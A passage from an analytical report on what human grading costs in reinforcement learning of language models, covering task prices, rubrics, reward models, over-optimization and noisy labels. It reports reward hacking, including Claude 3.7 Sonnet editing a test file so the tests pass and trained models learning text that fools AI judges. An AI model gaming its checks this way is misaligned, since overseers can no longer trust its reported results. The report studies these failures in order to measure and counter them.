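| $7.50 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $240 |

A price in the thousands of dollars is justified only with the highest rollout cost and equal spending. The table also shows that paying people $1,000 for a task costs 31 times as much as the computing if a rollout costs ten cents, about three times as much if it costs $1, and less than half as much if it costs $7.50.

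A commenter on the same Redwood Research blog post thought the estimate of 100 to 1,000 rollouts was too low and suggested 10,000, based on 100 training steps with 100 rollouts each. But a training batch normally mixes many tasks, so 10,000 is the count for the whole run. It would apply to a single task only if the model trained on nothing else, and computing would then cost at least $1,000 per task, even at ten cents per rollout.

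Only the highest prices that Barber and Denain collected overlap with Mechanize's prediction. Mechanize's own staff have since described a market that fits the prediction poorly. In the 2026 discussion, the engineer Stephen Yang says that laboratories need so many training tasks that they want to buy cheaper ones in very large numbers. He says they pay more per task for the tests that researchers use to choose and tune training methods. Erdil adds that a run uses fairly little computing on any single training task. Training tasks may still have become more expensive than in 2025, but the discussion gives no prices.

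### What laboratories spend on tasks

In September 2025, the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, the largest reported figure for one developer. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development, about $19 billion, and conclude that computing will still cost far more. The figures are for different companies, and Anthropic's plan may have changed. But Barber and Denain include the computing for experiments, which Zhu and Kang left out, and reach the opposite conclusion.

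At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Two passes through them, with 16 rollouts per task each time, would produce 32 million graded samples, about six times as many as in R1-Zero's run.

Suppliers' revenue shows that the market is large, although the figures mix training tasks with other work. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write tasks and assess answers, earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document reported by The Information and summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general models behind AI products. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year. If they earned $100 an hour on average, that would pay for 4.1 million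 hours of work, more than the 2.7 million hours it would take to grade all of R1-Zero's samples at 30 minutes each.

Snorkel AI sells finished datasets and environments instead of charging for labour. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that Snorkel's annualised revenue rose from roughly $20 million to more than $350 million in the year to September 2026. Its experts devise the tasks and rubrics, and AI does much of the quality checking. If such automation works, each task could take fewer human hours even as its price rises.

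Chinese developers buy from the same suppliers. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* cites industry sources who estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives a similar total and says that environments account for only part of it.

Some of these purchases are ready-made datasets that the supplier sells to several developers, who share the cost of the same expert work. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive task costs four to five times as much as one the supplier can resell. A task that costs $1,000 with exclusive rights might cost $200 to $250 without them, and the human cost per sample in the first example would fall from $31.25 to between $6 and $8.

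### Rubrics for tasks with no single right answer

Writing, advice and slide presentations usually have no reference answer to match, so developers rely on rubrics and AI judges. Patel and Kourabi report that laboratories recruit people with science doctorates to write hard questions and answers, as well as rubrics for the judges. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics, though some companies were trying to have models write them.

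A rubric costs less per task if it applies to a whole class of tasks. If consultants and designers charge $10,000 for a rubric that works for 1,000 different slide presentations, it adds $10 to the cost of each task. A rubric like those in *PaperBench* has hundreds of criteria specific to one research paper, so its full cost falls on that one task.

OpenAI used an AI judge with a rubric to train its reasoning models to follow safety rules while refusing fewer harmless requests. AI models generated all the training data. Patel and Kourabi report that the trained models also handled unfamiliar safety situations well. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, learned partly from tasks with known answers and partly from tasks that another model graded against a rubric.

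Alibaba used several kinds of grader to train Qwen3, released in 2025. The first stage of reinforcement learning used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs, which Alibaba had filtered to be new to the model and difficult but solvable. The second stage covered more than 20 kinds of task. Programs graded some of the rollouts, and AI judges graded others, sometimes with a reference answer. Alibaba did not publish how many samples this stage used.

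These cases show that developers use rubrics in training, but not how much the rubrics help, because Patel and Kourabi don't compare the models with the same models trained without them. OpenAI also had more than 260 physicians help write rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Patel and Kourabi argue that developers can train on anything they can measure with a rubric, but this is true only if the judge applies the rubric well and the rubric covers what matters.

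People also have to check the judge. OpenAI's documentation advises customers to have experts grade answers of varying quality, confirm that the judge ranks them in the same order, and add difficult cases as they turn up. The cost of this work doesn't grow with the number of rollouts either, but the formula leaves it out unless the developer includes it in the price of the tasks.

### Where written grading fails

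People often can't say in advance what would make a piece of work good. A researcher at one of the newer AI laboratories told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a coding task's tests even though some make better engineering trade-offs than others. In Mechanize's discussion, Erdil gives the example of designing the interface through which programs use a service. He says the people who will depend on the service know what they need from it, but a task-writer would have to anticipate all those needs before seeing any design.

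The model can also pass the tests without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Patel and Kourabi report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a file of tests to make them all pass instead of fixing its code. Models have also looked up the solution in later versions of the same code. Builders can block these tricks once they know about them, but finding them takes many rounds of testing and makes each task more expensive.

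Incomplete tests are harder to deal with. Erdil describes a model writing a pop-up window with a text box. If a user selects the text by dragging the mouse and lets go outside the window, the window closes and everything is lost. The code still passes an ordinary test, which opens the window, enters some text and clicks "save". The tests that come with open-source code are especially prone to this problem, because developers wrote them to catch later mistakes in their own code, not to grade someone else's.

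Such tests can also be too strict. A task may ask for a new field on a form while the test checks for it under a label that the instructions don't mention. A model then gets the reward only if it happens to guess the label, however good its form is. Erdil thinks that training on many tasks like this teaches models to guess what the tests will check and neglect the rest. He bases this on his experience of how models behave and reports no controlled experiment.

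More thorough tests help, but they may have to be very thorough. Mechanize gives models 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The task is fully checkable, because a grader can compare every frame with a perfect copy of the console. The models' programs typically start games correctly but go wrong once someone plays. Most of the models test only whether the game starts, and a task-writer who did the same would give high grades to programs that nobody could use.

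Rubrics have the same weakness. ChinaTalk notes that the first version of a rubric may reward the wrong behaviour. A rubric for slide presentations might ask for clear text, a consistent design and a recommendation on the last slide. A consultant who read the slides would notice that the recommendation didn't follow from the figures, but a judge that checks only those criteria would still give the slides full marks.

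OpenAI's documentation suggests having experts evaluate the model's answers independently to find such failures, since a model that has learned to exploit its grader will score well with the grader and badly with the experts. This brings back some of the cost of grading by hand. If experts regraded 1% of samples at $50 each, the cost would rise by 50 cents per sample. That is less than 2% of the $31.25 in the first example, but about a quarter of the $1.95 per sample for the same task with 256 rollouts.

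## Training a model to grade in place of people

Expert grades on a small share of the rollouts can expose a faulty rubric. A developer can also use those grades to train a reward model, which can grade all the other rollouts for as long as it stays accurate.

### The original method

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this approach to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. They ruled out having a person reward these agents directly, because the agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. With a reward model grading instead, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

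Three processes ran side by side. The agent practised and learned from the rewards that the reward model predicted. The software picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model adjusted to fit all the choices made so far. If it gives the two clips total rewards of r_1 and r_2, it predicts that

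$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Two clips with equal total rewards each have a 50% predicted probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the probability to 73% for the higher-scoring clip, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable. Later work on language models uses the same formula to compare whole answers instead of clips.

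People took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, or less than an hour of work, the robots did nearly as well on eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, or about five hours. Some agents matched or beat those trained on the game's own score, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written down a reward, from 900 comparisons.

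Comparing the clips took people little time. Some earlier researchers had people compare whole sequences of behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues estimate would take about ten times as long per comparison. A second or two is enough to show whether a robot is falling over, but is much less likely to show whether an agent that edits files for several hours has done something harmful. A developer training such an agent therefore can't count on labels that take five seconds each.

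### InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The training data included example answers to about 13,000 prompts and rankings of the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels.

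Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, so the 33,000 rankings contained between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The number of comparisons overstates how much the reward model could learn, because comparisons from one ranking overlap so much that the model overfitted in a single pass when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were separate. The contractors also agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned a blend of their preferences.

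Three years later, DeepSeek trained R1's reward models largely or entirely without such rankings. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-V3 judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the helpfulness model. To guard against bias, DeepSeek varied the order of the two answers at random, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and made sure that the preferred answers were about as long as the rejected ones. A second reward model learned to recognise unsafe answers from 106,000 examples labelled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek doesn't say whether people or a model applied the guidelines for these labels.

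If people had provided all these labels, they would have made 172,000 judgements and read 238,000 answers, because each pair contains two answers. The two reward models graded at most 204,800 samples in R1's final run, so people could have graded all of those samples directly and read fewer answers. A reward model saves labour only when it grades many more samples than people labelled to train it, either in one long run or across several runs and experiments.

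DeepSeek avoided that labour by using AI labels. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Lee and others in which training on AI preferences aligned models about as well as training on human preferences. But AI labels don't solve the problem of reward hacking. DeepSeek used its preference reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one case it charted, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the language model got worse at Codeforces programming problems.

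### How over-optimization happens

Researchers call it over-optimization when the score from a stand-in grader keeps rising while quality, as the trusted grader would judge it, falls. This can happen even with a reward model that looks excellent when training starts.

1. People label answers from the starting model, and the developer trains a reward model on them. Suppose it agrees with people on 99% of the starting model's answers, which get 6 out of 10 on average. The other 1% of answers cite impressive sources that don't exist. The reward model gives these 9, and a careful person would give them 2.
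2. Reinforcement learning begins. About one group of 16 rollouts in seven contains an answer with invented sources. That answer scores far above its group's average, so the update makes such answers more likely.
3. The changed model invents sources more often, more groups contain such answers, and further updates reinforce the habit.
4. Eventually every answer cites invented sources. The reward model's average score has risen from 6.03 to 9, while a person's average would have fallen from 5.96 to 2.

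Hardly any of the answers labelled at the first step resemble those the model gives at the last step, so the labels are of little use for grading the later answers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that training on a fixed set of preferences is limited by which answers the set covers. The remedy is to have people grade a sample of the current model's answers, then retrain the reward model on the new labels and continue training.

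A developer can also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. This slows the drift but also limits how much the model can learn. DeepSeek says it used programs to grade reasoning problems because reward models are prone to reward hacking in large runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates training.

### Counting the labels

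A developer who keeps a reward model up to date needs people for three jobs:

$$\text{labels} = \text{first batch} + (\text{refreshes} \times \text{labels per refresh}) + \text{labels for checking}$$

People label a first batch of answers to train the reward model before the run, then label some of the current model's answers each time the reward model is retrained. They also grade a separate sample to check whether quality is still rising. A longer run needs more retraining and more checks, so human labour grows with the length of training, though much more slowly than if people graded everything.

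More frequent refreshes may reduce the total. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares several schedules on a nine-billion-parameter model. On the "offline" schedule, all the labels are for answers from the starting model. On the "periodic" schedule, the developer collects new labels after every 25,600 choices and retrains both models from the beginning. On the "online" schedule, both models update after every 64 choices.

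The best online version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline result from 200,000. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks predicted which of any two would win. The software then asked for a choice between the two answers on which the predictions varied most. Earlier online methods had collapsed partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to each reward signal.

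A reward model made all of these choices instead of people. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had trained it on real human feedback. The same reward model measured the final result, so an answer that exploited its errors would have counted as an improvement. The tenfold saving shows how quickly one model can learn another's preferences, and people may be harder to learn from. Asghari and colleagues also project that one million choices could eventually be as effective as a billion, but this projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices they tested.

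If people made the choices on an online schedule, the run would have to stop for many short waits. Twenty thousand choices in batches of 64 make about 313 rounds. If 64 people worked at once and each choice took five minutes, the waits would add about 26 hours to the run, which is tolerable. At an hour per choice, they would add about 13 days of continuous work.

### Ye and Benton's experiments with scarce expert grades

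Ye and Benton trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan the first experiment in an AI safety project. They also trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to write short stories of about 1,000 words.

Two stronger models played the role of the human expert, Claude Opus 4.5 for the research plans and Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories. They wrote a detailed critique of each piece of work and then scored it out of 100. The grader trained to replace the expert was based on the same small model as the model whose work it graded. This setup imitates a future in which people supervise models through graders no more capable than those models.

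Direct training on roughly 100,000 expert grades raised the average score by 18 points for research plans and 39 points for stories. They then measured how much of this gain each cheaper method recovered:

$$\text{gain recovered} = \frac{\text{score with the cheaper method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with direct expert grading} - \text{starting score}}$$

A method that recovers 35% of the gain therefore adds about 6 points for the plans and 14 for the stories. Ye and Benton stopped the direct runs by hand when the models' outputs started to become too alike, so those runs don't establish a firm maximum.

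| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader with the expert's instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Expert's judgement added to the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on fewer expert grades | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on more expert grades | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

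The main prompting method gave the grader a rubric, which the expert model wrote after seeing ten graded examples. The software produced 20 candidate rubrics for stories, or ten for research plans, and used the three whose grades best matched the expert's. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded another 100 samples to check whether the scores it gave had started to fall.

Most of the expert's work went into selection and checking. A rubric needed only ten graded examples, but comparing the candidates took 800 expert grades for stories and 960 for research plans. The entire run for stories used about 3,000 expert grades. Nearly all the improvement came before the second rubric update. After that, the model soon learned to get high scores from each new rubric without writing better stories.

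For research plans, expert updates did not improve the grader, which recovered 39% of the gain without them and about 35% with them. The 30-fold saving is relative to full expert grading, but a developer could have done as well with the original prompt.

The better method fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's complete critiques and scores, adding new examples at regular intervals. On the lightest schedule for stories, the expert graded 3,000 samples at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 steps. On the heaviest, it graded 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 steps. The first batch had to be large because training on only a few critiques made the grader agree with the expert less than it had before.

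The written critiques mattered a great deal. When Ye and Benton gave the grader as many examples as on the heaviest schedule but included only the scores, over-optimization began within 200 steps of every refresh. Critiques alone worked as well as critiques with scores. A human expert might therefore write critiques and leave the scoring to the grader, but a useful critique probably takes longer to write than a score.

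For the research plans, a tenfold saving would reduce the cost of human grading from $5 million to $500,000, and the work to about 2.4 person-years. If writing a critique doubled the grading time, the cost would be $1 million, a fivefold saving.

Another experiment supports the case for fresh labels. Ye and Benton took the graders from successive stages of a story run and used each one, without further updates, to train the starting model again. The first grader, which had seen only the starting model's stories, did not recover the full gain, but graders that had also seen stories from later in training did. Testing the graders on the starting model's stories would not have revealed this difference, because they all agreed with the expert about equally well on those stories.

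For the prompting methods, they also tried to save labels by having the expert grade selected samples, such as those on which the grader's own scores varied most. This was no better than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues chose clips in a similar way, which sometimes made their results worse, so the technique's success in the study by Asghari and colleagues may not carry over to other tasks.

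### How many labels a longer run might need

The lightest story schedule gives a rough estimate of how many labels a larger run would need. It used 64 samples per step and 500 steps between refreshes, which is 32,000 samples per refresh, or 21 for every fresh expert grade. The prompting runs used 100 grades per check, with a check every 50 steps, or 3,200 samples.

Applying these rates to a run the size of R1-Zero's requires a guess about what makes a grader go out of date. The developer should refresh the grader every 500 steps if it depends on the number of updates to the model, or every 32,000 samples if it depends on the number of samples the model has learned from. R1-Zero's steps were eight times as large, so the second assumption requires eight times as many refreshes. The costs below assume that each label takes a person 30 minutes at $100 an hour.

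| What makes the grader go out of date | First batch | Refreshes | Checks | Total labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 3,000 | 20 × 1,500 = 30,000 | 208 × 100 = 20,800 | 53,800 | $2.7 million |
| Number of samples | 3,000 | 166 × 1,500 = 249,000 | 1,664 × 100 = 166,400 | 418,400 | $21 million |

People would grade between 1% and 8% of the 5.3 million samples. Grading all of them would cost $266 million. At both ends of that range, about 40% of the labels people produce would be used to check the grading model, although a developer who refreshed the model at fixed intervals, as Ye and Benton did when fine-tuning, could check it less often.

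These totals are probably too low. The lightest schedule recovered only about 80% of the gain for stories. Ye and Benton also tested it on much shorter runs, and training became unstable towards the end of them. For research plans, later refreshes often barely improved the grader's agreement with the expert. If each refresh helps less than the last, a long run may reach a point where more labels no longer prevent over-optimization.

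### Why agreement with the expert is a poor test of a grader

A developer could save labels by testing a grader before the run and trusting it if it agreed well enough with the expert. Ye and Benton examined whether such a test can predict the result. If each update makes a rollout more likely in proportion to its advantage (the cheap grader's score relative to the group), then to a first approximation

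$$\text{change in the expert's average score} \propto \text{average of } (\text{expert's score} \times \text{advantage from the cheap grader})$$

Training should therefore improve the model as long as the two graders' relative scores are positively correlated, but in practice this was only a rough guide. Of two graders made in a similar way, the one that agreed more with the expert usually produced the better model, but the expert's scores sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. Estimates based on this reasoning nearly always predicted improvement, even when the expert's scores were falling. Measuring the correlation reliably took about 1,000 expert grades.

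Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found an even larger gap between agreement and results. In the study, carried out mostly at Meta, they tested whether AI judges grade better if they reason before giving a score. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the trusted reference. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples it provided.

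Some judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning before its score and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three small language models for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge score the results. The table shows how well five judges agreed with the reference judge before the language models were trained, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

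| Judge | Agreement before training | Reference judge's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned without the reference judge's examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
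| 8 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement led to over-optimization, while one of the two with the lowest agreement did not. Larger judges without reasoning delayed over-optimization but never prevented it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Judges that reasoned at greater length, writing about 980 tokens per answer, produced models that got higher scores from the reference judge than models trained with judges that wrote 200 or 43 tokens.

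A judge that reasons takes a lot of compute to run, because it has to write out its thoughts about every rollout. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs for the judge, as many as they used to train the model. When the judge compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them individually, training took about six times as long on the same hardware, because the judge had to compare each answer in a group with every other. A group of eight requires 28 comparisons, and a group of 16 requires 120.

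The best-scoring model had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that AI judges rated highly, so the reasoning judges were less successful than they first appeared. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers by hand and found the same trick in all of them. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

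The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. This model, which has eight billion parameters, scored about 90% on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a widely used test graded by GPT-4.1. That put it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. So checking with a second AI judge might not have revealed the problem.

Liu and colleagues kept each judge fixed throughout training, so they didn't test whether updating the judges with fresh labels would have helped. Fresh labels from the reference judge probably wouldn't have stopped this trick, since that judge also rated it highly. Labels from people could have, because people could see that the answers were useless.

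### How much human judgement a reward model preserves

Ye and Benton's results show that a small model can learn to grade much as a larger one does, but not that it can learn to grade as a human expert does, or that a researcher would also rate highly a model that Opus 4.5 rates highly. The expert and the grader for the research plans were both Claude models and may both miss problems that a person would notice. Ye and Benton acknowledge that an AI expert's preferences are simpler than a real expert's. They also ran each method only once or twice.

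Using people instead of the AI expert would also affect the budget. An AI expert can write long critiques at any hour without tiring, at the same cost per grade. Human experts may disagree about what makes a good plan, and they may write three lines where Opus wrote a page. The fine-tuning method depended on detailed critiques, so shorter comments could make the grader less robust or increase the number of labels it needs.

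Christiano and colleagues still provide the best measurement of this difference. They compared human choices with simulated ones based on the true reward. In the robot tasks, a human choice was usually worth between half and one simulated choice. In most of the Atari games, human choices did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only matched the results of 40% fewer simulated choices. If the same held for expert critiques, Ye and Benton's tenfold saving would be fivefold to tenfold. But a research plan has little in common with a clip of a simulated robot, and human mistakes about a plan may be harder to average out.

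Reward models therefore match human judgement best on the kinds of answer that people have recently labelled. If they are refreshed often with labels from people rather than from another model, they could probably cut the human work on many tasks by a factor of about ten. Without a final check by people, a developer can't tell whether a high score reflects good work or a trick like the one Liu and colleagues found.

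That trick was easy to find because every answer used it. Rare faults are much harder to catch. If a fault occurs in a fraction f of rollouts and people always recognise it, the chance that it turns up at least once in n inspected rollouts is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

People who inspect 100 rollouts have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 3% of rollouts, a 63% chance if it occurs in 1%, and a 10% chance if it occurs in 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest of these faults, they would have to inspect about 3,000 rollouts. At 30 minutes per rollout and $100 an hour, one such check would cost $150,000. A reward model may also miss a rare fault if none of its labelled examples contains one. If an agent very occasionally does something harmful, the reward model could therefore lack human judgement about the behaviour that the developer most wanted people to judge.

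## Training on fewer or less accurate human grades

A developer who wants people to grade every sample can cut the cost by doing a much smaller run or by accepting quicker, less accurate grades. But reports of training on very little data often refer only to the number of problems, and the model may still have attempted those problems millions of times.

### Few problems can still mean many grades

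In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model (1.5 billion parameters) from Alibaba's Qwen family on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, almost as high as after training on 1,209 problems.

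The software filled each batch with 128 copies of the sail problem and sampled eight answers to each, for a total of 1,024 graded samples per step. The table shows how many graded samples some runs had used when they reached their best score.

| Training problems | Steps | Graded samples | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 0 | 36.0% |
| One problem in number theory | 20 | 20,480 | 64.0% |
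| Another problem in number theory | 220 | 225,280 | 70.6% |
| The sail problem | 1,860 | 1,904,640 | 74.0% |
| 1,209 problems | 1,160 | 1,187,840 | 75.2% |

The run on the sail problem saved the work of writing 1,208 answer keys, but it used more grades than the run on 1,209 problems. If people had graded its samples at ten minutes each and $50 an hour, the grading would have cost about $16 million. Wang and colleagues picked the sail problem using the results of an earlier 500-step run on the full set, which took another 512,000 graded samples. Most of the other problems they tried individually also raised the score by about 30 points, so they may not have needed to choose so carefully.

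The grades may have contributed very little to the score of the run that peaked after only 20,480 samples. When Wang and colleagues removed the grades and only encouraged the model to vary its output, the score still rose to 63.4%. They suggest that much of the improvement in some runs came from the model learning the expected answer format. Grades made a clearer difference on the harder problems of AIME 2024, where the model scored 8.8% without them and 17.5% after training with them on the sail problem.

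Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), who worked at the data supplier Snorkel AI, used both few problems and few grades in *Learning from Less*. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on 100, 200 or 500 computer-generated puzzles. The model had to count numbers that met certain conditions, solve problems about graphs (networks of points and lines), or track objects moving on a grid. Some training sets contained only easy puzzles, while others mixed easy, medium and hard ones.

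| | Counting | Graphs | Objects on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded samples per run | 19,200 | 9,600 | 20,000 |
| Starting model | 31.3% | 29.4% | 26.1% |
| 100 easy puzzles | 21.9% | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| 100 mixed puzzles | 44.2% | 29.1% | 56.6% |
| 500 easy puzzles | 44.2% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
| 500 mixed puzzles | 35.5% | 34.0% | 55.7% |

(The sample counts assume that the batch size refers to prompts. That is the likelier reading, because two of the three batches would otherwise be too small to hold one group of rollouts.)

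On the counting puzzles, training on 100 mixed puzzles worked as well as training on 500 easy ones. Bauer and colleagues call this a fivefold gain in sample efficiency, counting each puzzle as one sample. But both runs used 19,200 grades, so paying people to grade every rollout would have cost the same for each. They trained each model only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. On the graph puzzles, more than half of the rollouts contained no readable answer, mainly because the model ran out of space.

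Choosing problems of the right difficulty can make each grade more useful. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast a model improves on a problem under GRPO. If the model solves the problem with probability p and every grade is correct, the improvement from one step is proportional to

$$[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

The improvement is largest when p is 50%. It is about a fifth as large at 10%, and less than a hundredth as large at 1%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* halved the computing by steering training towards problems with p near 50%. This probably saved grades too, though GPU-hours don't measure that directly.

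Other methods reduce the number of problems. Bauer and colleagues cite an earlier method, LIMR, in which training on 1,400 selected problems matched the results of training on 8,500. They also cite a study in which up to 25 passes over the same problems worked nearly as well as training on new ones. Both methods would save money for a developer who pays people to write tasks, but every new rollout would still need a grade.

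### What a small run costs and what it can teach

A run with as many graded samples as Phi-4-reasoning-plus, at ten minutes per grade and $50 an hour, would cost

$$46{,}080 \times \tfrac{1}{6}\text{ hour} \times \$50 = \$384{,}000$$

That is 7,680 hours of work, which four people could do in a year. At ten minutes per grade and $50 an hour, grading each of the puzzle runs would cost between $80,000 and $167,000. Many companies could afford that, including some that don't train leading models. By comparison, the 100,000 half-hour grades for Ye and Benton's research plans came to $5 million.

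Small training runs can teach a model to do much better at one kind of work. In the puzzle experiments, accuracy on the grid puzzles roughly doubled. Ye and Benton's small models wrote much better stories and research plans, according to the AI models that stood in for experts. There is less evidence that the improvement spreads to other work. Training on the sail problem raised the model's score on an easy set of science questions from 48.0% to 52.0%, but Bauer and colleagues did not test whether training on their puzzles improved anything else.

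These runs also started from models that could already do part of the task. Phi-4, for instance, had learned from worked answers. The model that Wang and colleagues used could usually do every step of the sail problem except the last, which was a cube root. Its most common answer for the cube root was correct to one decimal place.

The starting model can matter more than the number of problems. Training on the sail problem raised a larger Qwen mathematics model's average score across six tests by 17.8 points. The same training raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, by only 1.5 points, and training on all 1,209 problems raised Llama's score by only 2.3.

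OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who train its o4-mini model on their own tasks, recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. It warns that the method can't help a model that never succeeds at the task. The equations of Rad and colleagues imply the same. A developer with such a model would first have to teach it another way, for example with worked answers written by people.

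### How wrong grades weaken the signal

Human graders make mistakes, especially when they work quickly. Suppose each grade is a pass, worth 1, or a fail, worth 0. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that fail. On average, a right answer then earns 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate. The difference between them is

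$$J = 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate})$$

With perfect grading, J is 1. If graders pass 10% of wrong answers and fail 20% of right ones, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.7. If graders toss a coin, J is 0 and the grades contain no information. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

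Rad and colleagues tested how wrong grades affect the training of a three-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs. Unit tests gave the correct grades, and the software then changed some of them at random. Each run used about 164,000 graded samples (10,239 problems × 8 rollouts × 2 passes), and the table shows averages over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

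| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

When J was positive, the gain was roughly proportional to it. Training with a J of 0.7 produced 73% of the gain from perfect grades.

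This result suggests that, if grading errors are random, it is usually better to spend money on single grades for new rollouts than on second opinions. Judging by how often OpenAI's professional graders agreed, one grader was right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, those figures correspond to a J of 0.64 and 0.84. A majority vote therefore strengthens the signal by about 30%, but it costs 2.3 times as much as a single grade, even if the developer calls in the third grader only to settle disagreements. Even under a stricter statistical rule for averaging out random variation, by which the number of grades needed grows with 1/J², each majority vote replaces only 1.7 single grades.

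At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, probably because the model was usually wrong. The model gets about 13 of every 100 answers right at the start. A grader who passes every right answer and 70% of the wrong ones gives 74 passes, 61 of them to wrong answers. A grader who fails 70% of the right answers and all the wrong ones gives only about four passes, all to right answers. The equations of Rad and colleagues imply that false negatives do more damage when a model is usually right, because they then outnumber the correct fails. Graders should therefore take particular care before passing an answer on a hard task.

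### Whether more rollouts can make up for wrong grades

According to Rad and colleagues' theory, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result, as long as J is positive. With a J of 0.5, the model would need about twice as many steps. Their experiments fit the prediction that errors slow learning, but the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when models trained with worse grades were still behind. They say they can't tell from these runs what the final result would be.

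Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether extra rollouts could make up for poor grading. They trained Qwen models of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They set each of the two error rates at six levels from 0% to 50% and used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt, which made 108 runs for each model. They conclude that more computing can't fully make up for poor grading.

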